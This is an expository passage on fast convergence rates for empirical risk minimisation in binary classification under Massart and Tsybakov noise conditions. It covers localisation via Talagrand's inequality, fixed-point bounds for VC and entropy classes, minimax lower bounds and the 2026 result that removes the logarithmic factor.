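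The next table gives numerical solutions of the inequality for the running example. The middle row is for the case where |2η(X) − 1| is uniform between 0 and 1. In that case, a classifier that disagrees with g* on a fraction d of cases has an excess risk of at least d²/2, so B = √2.

| α | Assumption | Rate | Bound, n = 10,000 | Bound, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | n^(−1/2) | 0.046 | 0.0045 |
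| 1/2 | uniform margin, B = √2 | n^(−2/3) | 0.022 | 0.00094 |
| 1 | Massart noise with h = 0.5, B = 2 | n^(−1) | 0.0063 | 0.000063 |

ERM does not use α, B, h or q. It always picks the classifier with the fewest training errors, and its excess risk is smaller when the distribution is favourable. Tsybakov calls this property robustness to the margin, and it means the learner does not need to estimate how noisy the labels near the boundary are.

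The guarantee, however, depends on the noise condition, so someone with 10,000 examples can state the bound of 0.0063 only if they have reason to believe that h is at least 0.5.

### How η crosses one half

For a single feature, the noise condition translates into the shape of η near the decision boundary. Let X be uniform on [0, 1], let η rise through 1/2 at x = 1/2, and let

|2η(x) − 1| = |2x − 1|^k.

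For k = 1, η is a straight line from 0 to 1. As k grows, η becomes flatter around the boundary, with a plateau of labels that are close to coin flips. For k = 0, η jumps from 0 to 1. The inequality |2η(x) − 1| ≤ t holds exactly when |2x − 1| ≤ t^(1/k), which has probability t^(1/k). So q = 1/k, and

α = q/(1 + q) = 1/(1 + k).

If a classifier puts its threshold at 1/2 + s, it disagrees with g* on a fraction s of cases. Its excess risk is the integral of (2u)^k over u from 0 to s, which equals (2s)^(k+1)/(2(k + 1)). The disagreement s is therefore proportional to the excess risk raised to the power 1/(k + 1).

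| k | q | α | Rate | Excess risk with the threshold at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1 | n^(−1) | 0.05 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2/3 | n^(−3/4) | 0.011 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | n^(−2/3) | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | n^(−3/5) | 0.00017 |

A misplaced threshold adds less excess risk when η is flatter, but the rate is still slower because labels near a flat crossing give little information about where the boundary is. At the rates in the table, the threshold error s is of order n^(−1/(2k+1)), which is n^(−1/3) for k = 1 and n^(−1/5) for k = 2. The lower excess risk for a given s offsets only part of this increase in s.

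Mammen and Tsybakov (1999), in *Smooth Discrimination Analysis*, introduced the condition in this geometric setting, where the features can have any number of dimensions and the boundary is smooth. They assumed that the difference between the probability densities of the two classes is rarely small. If the densities have different slopes at the boundary, the margin exponent q is 1, which they considered perhaps the most interesting case. If the first m derivatives of the difference vanish at the boundary and some derivative of order m + 1 does not, then q = 1/(m + 1). This agrees with the one-dimensional example for k = m + 1.

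Tsybakov later credited that paper with first proving that, under mild assumptions on η near the boundary, rates can approach 1/n even when the best classifier makes errors.

### The same exponent under different names

Among the papers that established these results, the early ones use α for the margin exponent q, and many later ones use it for the variance exponent. So α = 1 can mean a rate of n^(−2/3) or n^(−1), depending on the paper.

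| Source | Symbol | Role in the source | Notation here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammen and Tsybakov | α | power of the threshold, which they call η | q |
| Tsybakov | α | power of the threshold t | q |
| Tsybakov | κ | excess risk is at least a constant times disagreement to the power κ | 1/α = (1 + q)/q |
| Massart and Nédélec | θ | the same power as κ | 1/α |
| Massart and Nédélec | h | smallest gap between the two label probabilities | h |
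| Audibert and Tsybakov | α | power of the threshold t, with exact ties excluded | q |
| van Erven and colleagues | β | power of the excess risk in the Bernstein condition | α |
| Hanneke, Wang and Xu | α | power of the excess risk | α |
| Hanneke, Wang and Xu | γ | smallest distance of η from 1/2 | h/2 |

Several of these papers also place the threshold on |η(X) − 1/2| instead of |2η(X) − 1|. This changes the constant C by a factor of 2^q and leaves the exponent as it is. For a finite class, the rate has three equivalent forms:

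n^(−1/(2−α)) = n^(−(1+q)/(2+q)) = n^(−κ/(2κ−1)).

### A condition on exponentials

Bernstein's inequality reaches a tail bound through the variance, but we can also put the assumption directly on the exponential that appears in its proof. van Erven and colleagues do this with their central condition, which requires that for some s > 0

E[e^(−s·D_g)] ≤ 1 for every g in the class.

In classification this has a simple meaning. Let p₁ be the probability that g is wrong and g° is right, and p₂ the probability that g is right and g° is wrong. Then D_g is 1 with probability p₁ and −1 with probability p₂, and the condition becomes

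p₁·(1 − e^(−s)) ≥ p₂·(e^s − 1), which simplifies to p₁ ≥ e^s·p₂.

So when g° disagrees with another classifier, g° must be right at least e^s times as often as it is wrong. Under Massart noise with h = 0.5, g* is right at least three times as often as it is wrong at every point, which gives s = log 3 ≈ 1.1.

The condition leads to a fast rate without Bernstein's inequality. By Markov's inequality, the probability that g makes no more training errors than g° is at most (E[e^(−u·D_g)])^n for any u > 0. The best u gives

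(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)^n ≤ e^(−n(√p₁ − √p₂)²).

If p₁ is at least 3p₂, the exponent is at least 0.268·n·r(g) in absolute value. The union bound then limits the excess risk of ERM in the running example to λ/0.268, or 0.0037, compared with 0.0063 from Bernstein's inequality. If g° is correct whenever it disagrees with g, p₂ is zero, the exponent becomes −n·r(g), and the bound is log(N/δ)/n = 0.0010. This is the same as the bound for the realisable case, whereas Bernstein's inequality gave 0.0042 for h = 1.

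For intermediate rates, van Erven and colleagues relax the requirement to E[e^(−s·D_g)] ≤ e^(sε) for every ε > 0, where s may shrink as ε does. If s is proportional to ε^(1−α), setting ε·s equal to a constant over n again gives a rate of order n^(−1/(2−α)). They prove that for bounded losses this condition and the Bernstein condition are equivalent up to constants.

The central condition is useful partly because it also covers problems outside classification. In density estimation with the loss −log f(Z), e^(−D) is the ratio of the candidate density to the best one. If the best one is the true density, the expectation of this ratio is at most 1, so the condition holds with s = 1, whatever the candidates are. Van Erven and colleagues also connect the central condition to mixability, a condition on the loss function that Vladimir Vovk developed for predicting sequences without probabilistic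 assumptions.

For unbounded losses, neither the central condition nor the Bernstein condition implies the other. The central condition restricts only how much the loss of g° can exceed that of g, whereas the Bernstein condition also restricts how far it can fall below. If a bad classifier occasionally has an enormous loss, the variance is large, but the classifier is also easier to reject. Van Erven and colleagues give such an example, where ERM has a fast rate although the Bernstein condition fails.

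### Several groups at once

*A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, October 2026) extends the Bernstein condition to predictors that must do well on many overlapping groups, such as patients grouped by age and by hospital. On each group, the predictor is compared with the best classifier for that group. Different groups can have different best classifiers, so the learner has to combine several members of the class.

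Their learner treats every pair of a classifier and a group as an expert that predicts only for members of that group. It gives more weight to experts with better records and averages the weights over the whole sample. If a suitable Bernstein condition holds on a group that makes up a share p of the population, the learner's excess risk on that group is of order log(N·G)/(np), up to a log log n term, where G is the number of groups. With N = 1,000, G = 20, n = 10,000 and p = 10%, this is about 1%, ignoring constants, compared with about 10% at the slow rate.

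The same predictor keeps the slow rate on groups where the condition fails, and it can be learned without knowing which groups those are. A group gets the fast rate if it has Massart noise and some member of the class agrees with g* throughout the group. The constant is then 1/h, as for a single population.

The condition has to hold for weighted mixtures of classifiers, because the learner outputs a mixture whose weights vary with group membership. A mixture can do better than the group's best classifier on one part of the group and worse on another, so its excess risk can be near zero even though it often disagrees with that classifier. Sun and colleagues construct distributions for which the condition holds with a constant of 6 for each classifier separately, but every learner still has an excess risk of at least 1/(14√(np)) on some group, with probability at least 28%.

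Massart noise also helps less than one might expect when the data come from several sources. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, consider k distributions that share the same Bayes classifier, which belongs to a class of VC dimension V. The learner must reach an excess risk of ε on every one of them. If the labels have no noise, about (V + k)/ε examples are enough in total. If each label is wrong with probability 1/4, they prove that the learner needs on the order of

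V/ε + k·min(1/ε², V/ε)

examples. With V = 9, k = 20 and ε = 1%, these formulas give 2,900 and 18,900, without constants and logarithms.

The learner needs extra examples because a classifier trained on pooled data may be good for some sources and bad for others, and the learner has to check which. Telling an error rate of 25% from one of 26% by counting errors takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, because the error count for a single classifier has its full variance. Alternatively, the learner can learn the Bayes classifier for that source and compare the two, which takes about V/ε examples. The comparison benefits from the small variance of the loss difference, but only if the learner has a near-optimal classifier to compare with.

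## How do the fast rates carry over to infinite classes?

The fast rates for finite classes come from applying Bernstein's inequality to each of the N classifiers and adding up the failure probabilities, which doesn't work when there are infinitely many. For the slow rate, we avoided this problem by counting labelings of the sample. But that argument bounds the largest deviation over the whole class, which stays at order √(V/n) even when the labels have little noise.

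The large deviations come from classifiers that often disagree with g*. If g* is in the class and the labels have Massart noise, the risk of those classifiers is too high for ERM to choose them, so only the classifiers near g* matter. But Massart noise bounds the distance from ĝ to g* by d(ĝ) ≤ r(ĝ)/h, which depends on the excess risk we want to bound. Localisation resolves this circularity by starting with a rough bound on the excess risk and using it to discard distant classifiers, which makes a better bound possible.

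### Talagrand's inequality

The loss difference D_g has sample average D̄_g = L_n(g) − L_n(g*) and expectation r(g), the excess risk. Let W(v) be the largest value of r(g) − D̄_g among the classifiers in the class that disagree with g* with probability at most v. The ERM classifier ĝ makes no more training errors than g*, so D̄_ĝ ≤ 0. If ĝ disagrees with g* with probability at most v, its excess risk is therefore at most W(v).

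We need a bound on W(v) that holds with high probability. McDiarmid's inequality gives one, but it uses only the range of the losses. It adds √(2·log(1/δ)/n) to the expectation of W(v). At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this term is 2.4 percentage points, however small v is.

Michel Talagrand proved an inequality in 1996 that keeps the variance. It does for the maximum over a class what Bernstein's inequality does for a single average. Bousquet (2002), in *A Bennett concentration inequality and its application to suprema of empirical processes*, sharpened it, and in that form it states that with probability at least 1 − δ

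W(v) ≤ E[W(v)] + √(2·(v + 4·E[W(v)])·log(1/δ)/n) + 2·log(1/δ)/(3n).

The expectation E[W(v)] accounts for searching among many classifiers, and the size of the class affects the bound only through this quantity. For a single classifier it is zero, and the bound reduces to Bernstein's inequality. The square-root term accounts for how much the maximum varies from one sample to the next. It contains v, the upper bound on the variance of each loss difference, plus a correction, because in an unlucky sample some classifier may disagree with g* more often than expected from its true probability of disagreement. The last term is the linear term of Bernstein's inequality.

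If v is 0.01 and E[W(v)] is 0.4 points, the square-root term is 0.39 points and the last term is 0.02 points, so W(v) is at most 0.81 points with 95% confidence. With v = 1, the inequality has no advantage over McDiarmid's. Bartlett and colleagues point out that the gain comes only from applying the inequality to subsets or rescaled versions of the class.

Koltchinskii (2006), in *Local Rademacher Complexities and Oracle Inequalities in Risk Minimization*, pairs Bousquet's bound on how far the maximum rises above its expectation with Klein's bound on how far it falls below. Klein's bound has the same form, with a larger constant in the last term. The maximum is therefore rarely far from its expectation, so working with the expectation instead loses little precision.

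### Shrinking the class step by step

Chaining gives a bound on E[W(v)]. Every classifier is now within v of g*, so the chain can begin with links of that size instead of the long links that dominated the total in the slow-rate proof. The signed average over such a link has a standard deviation of about √(v/n), and by Haussler's bound the logarithm of the number of links is of order V·(1 + log(1/v)). Later links shrink fast enough that the total is at most a constant times

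√(v·V·(1 + log(1/v))/n).

Massart and Nédélec prove this estimate for v down to about V·log(n/V)/n. Below that level, it fails because a classifier can easily disagree with g* on a much larger share of the sample than v.

The bound on W(v) limits r(ĝ). Under Massart noise, that limit gives a smaller v, so we can repeat the argument with the new v. The next table shows the results for V = 9, h = 0.5 and n = 10,000, with the constant set to 1 and the terms in δ omitted.

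| Round | Disagreement with g* is at most | So excess risk is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 0.97% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 0.93% |
| Limit | 1.8% | 0.90% |

Koltchinskii describes how to make such a calculation rigorous. Each round uses Talagrand's inequality once and fails with probability at most δ, so the probability that any of k rounds fails is at most kδ. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the fluctuation bound grows no faster than the square root of its argument, each round at least halves the logarithm of the ratio between the current bound and the limit. A bound that starts at 10,000 times the limit is therefore within 10% of it after seven rounds.

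### The fixed point

We can also find the limit directly, by asking which excess risk reproduces itself. Setting v = r/h in the chaining bound gives

r = √((r/h)·V·(1 + log(h/r))/n).

Squaring both sides and dividing by r gives

r = V·(1 + log(h/r))/(nh).

The bracket is at least 1 as long as r ≤ h, so r is at least V/(nh). Then h/r is at most nh²/V, and

r ≤ V·(1 + log(nh²/V))/(nh).

For a finite class, the corresponding result was a constant times log(N/δ)/(nh). The main change is that V·log(nh²/V) replaces log N.

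The general theorem of Massart and Nédélec uses two functions. The first describes how fast the largest fluctuation grows with distance from g*, and the second describes how far from g* a classifier with a given excess risk can be. The size of the class affects only the first, and the noise condition affects only the second. The excess risk of ERM is of the order of the fixed point at which the two balance. This point is unique because the fluctuation grows too slowly for them to balance more than once.

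Massart and Nédélec avoid the rounds by rescaling the class. For a candidate level s, let

R = max over g of (r(g) − D̄_g)/(r(g) + s).

If R is below 1/2, then r(ĝ) is less than half of r(ĝ) + s, and so r(ĝ) is less than s. Dividing by r(g) + s brings all the variances down to a common limit. Since d(g) ≤ r(g)/h and (r + s)² ≥ 4rs, each rescaled difference has a variance of at most

(r/h)/(r + s)² ≤ 1/(4hs).

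Peeling bounds the expectation of R by cutting the class into slices by distance from g* and applying the chaining bound to each slice. Applying Talagrand's inequality once then shows that R is below 1/2 with probability at least 1 − δ, provided s is a large enough multiple of the fixed point plus log(1/δ)/(nh).

With h = 0.5, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, log(1/δ)/(nh) is only 0.06 percentage points, compared with 0.90 for the fixed point. The constants are a bigger obstacle, because the version of the theorem that Bartlett and colleagues give with explicit constants multiplies the fixed point by 704. Even if the chaining constant were 1, the bound would be above 600% and so guarantee nothing.

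They also prove a version with a factor of 6. For this, they moderately enlarge the class by adding every loss difference multiplied by every number between 0 and 1, and call the resulting set the star-hull. Under the same optimistic assumption, this version gives about 6.4 points for V = 9, roughly half of the 13 points for the largest deviation over the whole class.

### The theorem for VC classes

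Massart and Nédélec state the result for ERM over a class of VC dimension V that contains g*, with expected excess risk and the worst distribution that satisfies Massart noise with margin gap h. For an absolute constant κ, whose value they don't compute, the expected excess risk is at most

- κ·√(V/n) if h ≤ √(V/n),
- κ·(V/(nh))·(1 + log(nh²/V)) if h > √(V/n).

At h = √(V/n) the logarithm is zero and the two expressions are equal. For V = 9 and n = 10,000, this happens at h = 0.03, where the most ambiguous labels are split 51.5 to 48.5. For smaller h, the noise condition doesn't improve the order of the bound.

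| Margin gap h | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3.0% | 0.17% |
| 0.1 | 3.1% | 0.072% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 0.035% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.020% |
| 1 | 0.72% | 0.011% |

These values leave out κ. As h rises above √(V/n), the logarithm at first grows faster than 1/h falls, so the fast expression is slightly larger than √(V/n) until h passes about 3.5·√(V/n). In the left-hand column, that threshold is about 0.105, so the entry for h = 0.1 is no better than the slow rate of 3.0%, which holds for every h.

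The same fixed-point calculation covers Tsybakov noise. Suppose the disagreement form of the condition is d(g) ≤ r(g)^α/h, where 1/h is now just a constant. Up to a constant, Massart and Nédélec's bound is then

(V·(1 + log(nh^(2/α)/V))/(nh))^(1/(2−α)),

provided h is at least (V/n)^(α/2). The exponent 1/(2 − α) is the same as for a finite class.

They also prove a version that replaces V and its logarithmic factor with the expected logarithm of the number of labelings the class produces on the actual training points. If the features take only V different values, that number is at most 2^V, and the logarithmic factor disappears. Whether any learner can avoid this factor in general is a question about lower bounds.

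### A small Bayes risk or a wide margin

Before this theorem, the usual way to improve on √(V/n) was through a small risk. Massart and Nédélec compare the two approaches on the earlier example in which labels agree with g* 75% of the time at every point, so that h = 0.5 and L(g*) = 0.25. Devroye and Lugosi's bound for ERM, which depends on the Bayes risk, is a constant times

√(L(g*)·V·(1 + log(n/V))/n).

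For V = 9 and without constants, the two bounds are as follows.

| n | Bound from the Bayes risk | Bound from the margin gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.53% | 0.020% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.062% | 0.0003% |

With a hundred times more data, the bound based on the Bayes risk shrinks by a factor of about 8, and the bound based on the margin gap shrinks by a factor of 60 to 70. Massart and Nédélec describe the margin bound as of the order of the square of the Bayes-risk bound.

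Both proofs divide the deviations by a weight, and the difference comes from the choice of weight. In the older proof, the weight depends on each classifier's risk, which is never below 25% here. In Massart and Nédélec's proof, it depends on the excess risk, which goes to zero as ĝ approaches g*.

The older bound, which uses the Bayes risk, is still better for some distributions. Suppose the labels are certain for 99.8% of inputs and almost fair coin flips for the rest. The Bayes risk is about 0.1%, but h is close to zero. At n = 10,000 and V = 9, again ignoring constants, the margin bound is 3% and the older bound is 0.27%.

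### Classes with infinite VC dimension

Some useful classes have an infinite VC dimension, such as all classifiers in the plane whose boundary is a smooth curve. Tsybakov measures the size of such a class by its bracketing entropy. We represent each classifier by the set of inputs where it predicts 1. A bracket of width ε is a pair of sets, one inside the other, such that a new input falls in the larger set but not the smaller with probability at most ε. The bracketing entropy H(ε) is the logarithm of the smallest number of these brackets needed to enclose every classifier in the class.

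For thresholds on a uniformly distributed feature, 1/ε brackets are enough. At ε = 0.01 the entropy is log(100), or 4.6. For richer classes, H(ε) grows like a power of 1/ε, and Tsybakov assumes that

H(ε) ≤ A·ε^(−ρ) for every ε between 0 and 1,

with some constant A and an exponent ρ between 0 and 1. Massart and Nédélec write r for ρ. For d features and a boundary with γ bounded derivatives, ρ = (d − 1)/γ. For example, a curve in the plane with two bounded derivatives has ρ = 1/2. To locate it to within ε, we can cut it into pieces of width √ε and choose among a fixed number of shapes for each piece, which gives an entropy of order 1/√ε.

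Tsybakov's result is that ERM over such a class has an expected excess risk of order n^(−θ/(2θ+ρ−1)), where θ = 1/α in the notation here. Dividing the top and bottom of the exponent by θ turns the rate into

n^(−1/(2 − α(1−ρ))).

| Exponent of 1/n | ρ near 0 | ρ = 1/2 | ρ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| α = 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/7 | 1/2 |
| α = 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The rate is n^(−4/7) for the smooth curve in the plane with α = 1/2, which holds when |2η(X) − 1| is uniform between 0 and 1. Reducing the excess risk tenfold then takes 56 times as much data, compared with 32 times for a finite class under the same noise and 100 times at the slow rate.

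The fixed-point argument leads to the same exponent. With brackets, Massart and Nédélec bound the fluctuation at variance v by a constant times

(1/√n)·∫₀^√v √H(x²) dx,

and for H(ε) = A·ε^(−ρ) the integral is proportional to v^((1−ρ)/2). Setting v = r^α gives r = r^(α(1−ρ)/2)/√n up to constants, and solving for r gives Tsybakov's rate. The integral is finite only if ρ is below 1. Otherwise the smallest links of the chain add up to more than the largest ones.

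Massart and Nédélec's version also shows how the bound depends on the margin gap h. Under Massart noise, the bound is of order (n·h^(1−ρ))^(−1/(1+ρ)), or n^(−1/2) if that is smaller. For ρ = 1/2, halving h increases the bound by 26%, whereas for a VC class it nearly doubles the bound.

ERM over all smooth boundaries is rarely practical, so Tsybakov's theorem also covers ERM over a finite list of candidates. For every classifier in the class, the list must contain a candidate that disagrees with it with probability at most a constant times n^(−1/(1+ρ)), the theorem's fastest rate, which holds for α = 1. Replacing the best classifier by its nearest candidate therefore adds at most the order of the rate to the excess risk, whatever α is, so the learner can fix the list without knowing the noise. The list can be long, however, because for ρ = 1/2 and n = 10,000, n^(−1/(1+ρ)) is about 0.2%, and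 with A = 1 the entropy bound allows about two billion candidates.

### A proof without localisation

In *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian–Rademacher–Shtarkov–MDL Complexity*, Grünwald and Mehta (2017) recover the rates for VC classes and for classes with polynomial entropy without restricting the class to a neighbourhood of the best classifier. For each g, they reweight the data distribution in proportion to e^(−s·D_g), so that examples on which g beats g° become more likely. They then take the largest probability that any reweighted distribution assigns to each possible sample, and add these up over all samples. The complexity of the class is the logarithm of this total, divided by s.

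For one classifier, the total is 1 and the complexity is zero. For N classifiers, the total is at most N, so the complexity is at most (log N)/s, as in the finite-class bounds. An infinite class can be divided into cells. Its complexity is then at most the logarithm of the number of cells, divided by s, plus the largest complexity of any cell. Talagrand's inequality gives a good bound for each cell because the cells are small, and we don't need to know where g° is because the cells cover the whole class.

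The noise condition affects the bound almost entirely through the largest s for which the central condition holds. Grünwald and Mehta see this near-complete separation of noise and class size as the main simplification over localisation.

### Estimating the fixed point from the data

All the fixed points above depend on the unknown distribution, through h or α. Using V or ρ also gives a worst-case bound, even if the class behaves simply on the inputs that occur. Local Rademacher complexity addresses this with a fixed point that the learner can compute. Unlike the ordinary Rademacher average, it takes the maximum only over functions close to a chosen centre.

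Bartlett and colleagues start from a fixed point defined by the distribution and modify it so that it can be computed from the data. They average over only the random signs, keeping the training data fixed, and measure distance on the training points instead of under the true distribution. They also centre the neighbourhood at the function ERM chose, because the best function is unknown. In a closely related theorem, they prove that, with high probability, the fixed point computed from the data is at least as large as the true one and at most a constant factor larger. The proven factor is 3,969 in the basic case, but the actual factor may be much smaller.

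For excess risk, their theorem requires a convex class, one that contains every weighted average of its members. Classes of 0-1 classifiers are not convex, but many classes in regression are. For a standard regression method based on a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, the fixed point is at most of order

min over j of (j/n + √((1/n)·(sum of all eigenvalues after the j-th))),

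where the eigenvalues are those of the matrix of similarities between training inputs, divided by n. If the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and n = 10,000, the minimum is about 0.13%, at j = 10. Keeping only the term for j = 0 would give 1%, the slow rate.

For 0-1 classification, Bartlett and colleagues centre the neighbourhood at zero loss, so it contains the classifiers with few training errors. This gives a small-risk bound with leading term √(L(g°)·r̂), where r̂ is the computed fixed point. The bound doesn't give a fast rate when g° has fixed positive risk, even under Massart noise.

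The learner can compute an upper bound on this complexity with an ERM algorithm that accepts weighted examples. The learner draws a random label for each training example and looks for the classifier that best fits the random labels while making few errors on the true ones. A number μ ≥ 0 sets the importance of the true labels. An example gets weight 1 + μ if its two labels agree and |1 − μ| if they differ. When they differ, the algorithm uses the random label if μ is below 1 and the true label if μ is above 1. The learner solves this problem for a range of μ and for several random draws.

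Koltchinskii bounds excess risk from the data, without requiring a convex class or the value of h. For each level t, the method considers all classifiers whose training error is within t of the lowest. It estimates the largest fluctuation among them from how often two of them disagree on the training points and how well their differences match random signs. The bound is the level t at which this fluctuation drops below a fixed fraction of t.

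In the running example, suppose that any two classifiers with training errors within 1 point of the minimum disagree on at most 2% of the examples. Ignoring constants, the fluctuation is then about √(2 · 0.02 · 0.00099), or 0.6 points, which is below 1 point, so the 1-point level passes the check. If two of them disagree on 40% of the examples, the fluctuation is 2.8 points and the level fails. A learner with 10,000 examples can run this check without assuming any margin gap.

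Koltchinskii concludes from the same theorem that, for a VC class and a fixed distribution, the excess risk of ERM falls faster than 1/√n whenever the classifiers with excess risk at most t all become close to one another as t shrinks. This requires no noise condition, but the speed depends on the distribution. Koltchinskii therefore considers fast rates typical, though they had come as a surprise in classification.

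The bound gives a slow rate, even if the true rate is fast, when several classifiers that differ substantially are equally good. In Koltchinskii's example, the loss of each function in the class is its own fair coin flip, 0 or 1, so every function has a risk of 50% and the excess risk is always zero. But any two functions differ on half of all cases, so the bound is at least a constant times √(log N/n) for N functions and n samples. With N = 1,000 and n = 10,000, that is 2.6 percentage points times the constant.

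Koltchinskii proves a sharper bound for such cases. It uses the distance from each near-best classifier to the closest one with lower excess risk, instead of the distances between near-best classifiers. In the coin-flip example, the bound is of order 1/n. But the learner can't easily estimate the distances in this bound from the data. When N is large but at most √n, the set of choices with training errors within 0.25·√(log N/n) of the minimum very probably leaves out some that are exactly as good as the rest.

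## Are these rates the best possible, and which algorithms reach them?

If the class contains g*, ERM under Massart noise has an expected excess risk of at most order V/(nh), times a logarithm. No learner can improve on V/(nh), and for some classes, including half-spaces, no learner can remove the logarithm either. Under Tsybakov noise with α strictly between 0 and 1, an algorithm from August 2026 removes the logarithm. These results place no limit on computing time, and the efficient algorithms known for noisy half-spaces do not reach the fast rate.

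### A lower bound from rare coins

The lower bound for the slow rate used V equally likely points, each labeled by its own biased coin, with a bias that shrank as n grew. Massart noise rules out biases below h, so the points must instead become rarer as n grows.

Suppose the class can label V points in every possible way. Each of V − 1 of these points has probability p, and its label is 1 with probability either (1 + h)/2 or (1 − h)/2, but the learner doesn't know which. The last point has the remaining probability, and its label is always 0. For every choice of these label probabilities, the labels satisfy the Massart noise condition and the class contains g*.

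The learner sees about np examples at each coin. If the directions are random, the two-coin argument shows that it picks the wrong label at a given coin with probability at least (1 − h√(np))/2, and each wrong label adds ph to the excess risk. The expected excess risk is therefore at least

(V − 1) · (ph/2) · (1 − h√(np)).

A large p gives the learner enough examples to find the directions, and a small p makes mistakes cheap. The best choice is p = 4/(9nh²), which gives

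2(V − 1)/(27nh).

Massart and Nédélec proved the bound with coins half as likely and a constant of 1/54 in place of 2/27.

For V = 10, n = 10,000 and h = 0.5, each of the nine coins appears fewer than two times on average in the training data, and together they make up 0.16% of all inputs. V/(nh) is 0.002, compared with 0.03 for √(V/n). The lower bound, including its constant, is 0.00013.

The nine probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so this choice of p requires h to be at least ⅔√((V − 1)/n), or 0.02 in the example. For a smaller h, we can use coins with exactly that bias, because a distribution with a larger gap also satisfies the weaker condition. The lower bound is then √((V − 1)/n)/9. Up to constants, no learner can therefore guarantee an expected excess risk below

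min(√(V/n), V/(nh)).

The argument doesn't assume that the learner outputs a member of the class, so it also covers improper learners.

### Half-spaces and the logarithm

ERM's upper bound contains the extra factor 1 + log(nh²/V), which is 6.5 in the example. If the class consists of all labelings of V points, ERM doesn't incur this factor, so V/(nh) is the exact order of the minimax rate. Massart and Nédélec showed that richer classes behave differently, and half-spaces are their main example. A half-space classifier predicts 1 on one side of a hyperplane (a straight line in the plane). In d dimensions these classifiers have VC dimension d + 1.

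If 1,000 equally likely points lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other 999. Suppose g* equals 1 at one unknown point and 0 at the others, and each label matches g* with probability 75%, so h = 0.5. With 10,000 examples, each point appears about 10 times.

If the learner had to decide the label of only one such point, it would be wrong about 5% of the time. Here it has to find the secret point among 999 ordinary ones, and its best guess is the point where 1s outnumber 0s by the most. This guess is wrong about 48% of the time, because a few ordinary points usually get many 1s by chance. An improper learner has the same difficulty, because it also has to identify the secret point to predict 1 there.

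In general, suppose g* answers 1 at D secret points out of N. A secret point stands out from the ordinary ones only if it appears about log(N/D)/h² times, so the learner needs about N·log(N/D)/h² examples. If N is slightly too large for the available n, the learner misses a constant fraction of the secret points. Each miss costs h/N, and the total is of order

(D/(nh)) · (1 + log(nh²/D)).

The construction requires a class that can pick out every set of D points among arbitrarily many. Half-spaces in d dimensions can do this for D up to d/2 if the points lie on the curve (t, t², …, t^d). For D chosen values t₁, …, t_D, the polynomial (t − t₁)² ⋯ (t − t_D)² is zero at the chosen points and positive at all others. Its degree is 2D, so for 2D ≤ d it is a linear function of the coordinates plus a constant. The half-space where it lies below a small enough threshold contains the chosen points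 and none of the others.

Massart and Nédélec's bound also contains a factor 1 − h, and they didn't know whether it could be removed. The factor comes from the information in each label, which grows without limit as h approaches 1. For improper learners, it can't be removed entirely, because they reach V/n without a logarithm when the labels have no noise. For any fixed h below 1, the minimax rate for half-spaces is of order (d/(nh))·(1 + log(nh²/d)), and ERM attains it.

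For the smooth boundaries of the previous section, Tsybakov proved that no learner can improve on ERM's rate of n^(−1/(2−α(1−ρ))) by more than a constant factor. The lower bound also holds for boundaries so rough that ρ is 1 or more, where the upper bound doesn't apply. With ρ = 2 and α = 1/2, for example, the lower bound is of order n^(−0.4), so no learner can guarantee even the rate 1/√n.

### Tsybakov noise: the gap that closed in 2026

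The rare-coin argument also works for Tsybakov noise. Suppose the condition allows |2η(X) − 1| ≤ t with probability t^q. We can then use V coins with bias s and total probability s^q. Each appears about n·s^q/V times, and the learner can't find the directions if that is below about 1/s². The largest such s is

s = (V/n)^(1/(2+q)),

and the excess risk is of order s · s^q = (V/n)^((1+q)/(2+q)), which equals (V/n)^(1/(2−α)). For q = 1, V = 10 and n = 10,000, the coins have a bias of 0.1 and carry 10% of the probability, so the excess risk is of order 1%.

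In Massart and Nédélec's bound for ERM, V·log(n/V) takes the place of V. This raises the 1% to about 3.6%, before constants. The gap between the two bounds stayed open for twenty years, until Hanneke, Wang and Xu found an algorithm with an excess risk, with probability at least 1 − δ, of at most a constant times

((V + log(1/δ))/n)^(1/(2−α)).

This matches the lower bound for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

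The algorithm splits the inputs into regions by noise level. To see why this removes the logarithm, suppose first that the learner knows the regions. On a region of probability m where the margin gap is about t, ERM has an excess risk of order

(V/(nt)) · log(n·m·t²/V).

The target is s^(1+q), which equals V/(ns).

- In the noisiest region, where the gap is below s, the Tsybakov condition limits the probability to s^q. The slow rate on such a small region is √(V·s^q/n), which is exactly s^(1+q).
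- In the cleanest region, the gap is above s·log(n/V). The logarithm in the gap cancels the logarithm in ERM's bound.
- In between, the gap doubles from one region to the next. A region with gap 2^j·s has probability of order at most (2^j·s)^q, so the logarithm is only of order j + 1, while the factor V/(nt) is 2^j times smaller than the target. The sum of (j + 1)/2^j over all j is finite.

The logarithm is therefore large only in regions where the factor in front of it is small. The gap doubles each time, so the algorithm needs few regions. With a million examples per unit of VC dimension, it separates them in six rounds.

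### Finding the noisy regions

The learner doesn't know η, so it has to find the noisy regions from the data. Like the 2024 algorithm for classes whose best member rarely errs, it looks for two near-optimal classifiers that often disagree. Their average error rate on the inputs where they disagree is 50%. If each has an excess risk of at most 0.5 points and they disagree on 10% of cases, then g* must err on at least

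1/2 − 0.005/0.10 = 45%

of those cases. The labels there are close to coin flips, and the algorithm moves the whole set where the two classifiers disagree into the noisier region.

It repeats this with fresh examples until no two near-optimal classifiers disagree much on the inputs that remain. The loss differences there have a small variance, which a fast rate requires. The Tsybakov condition limits how much probability can end up in the noisier region, so the search stops after a bounded number of steps. The next round searches the noisier region for a still noisier part.

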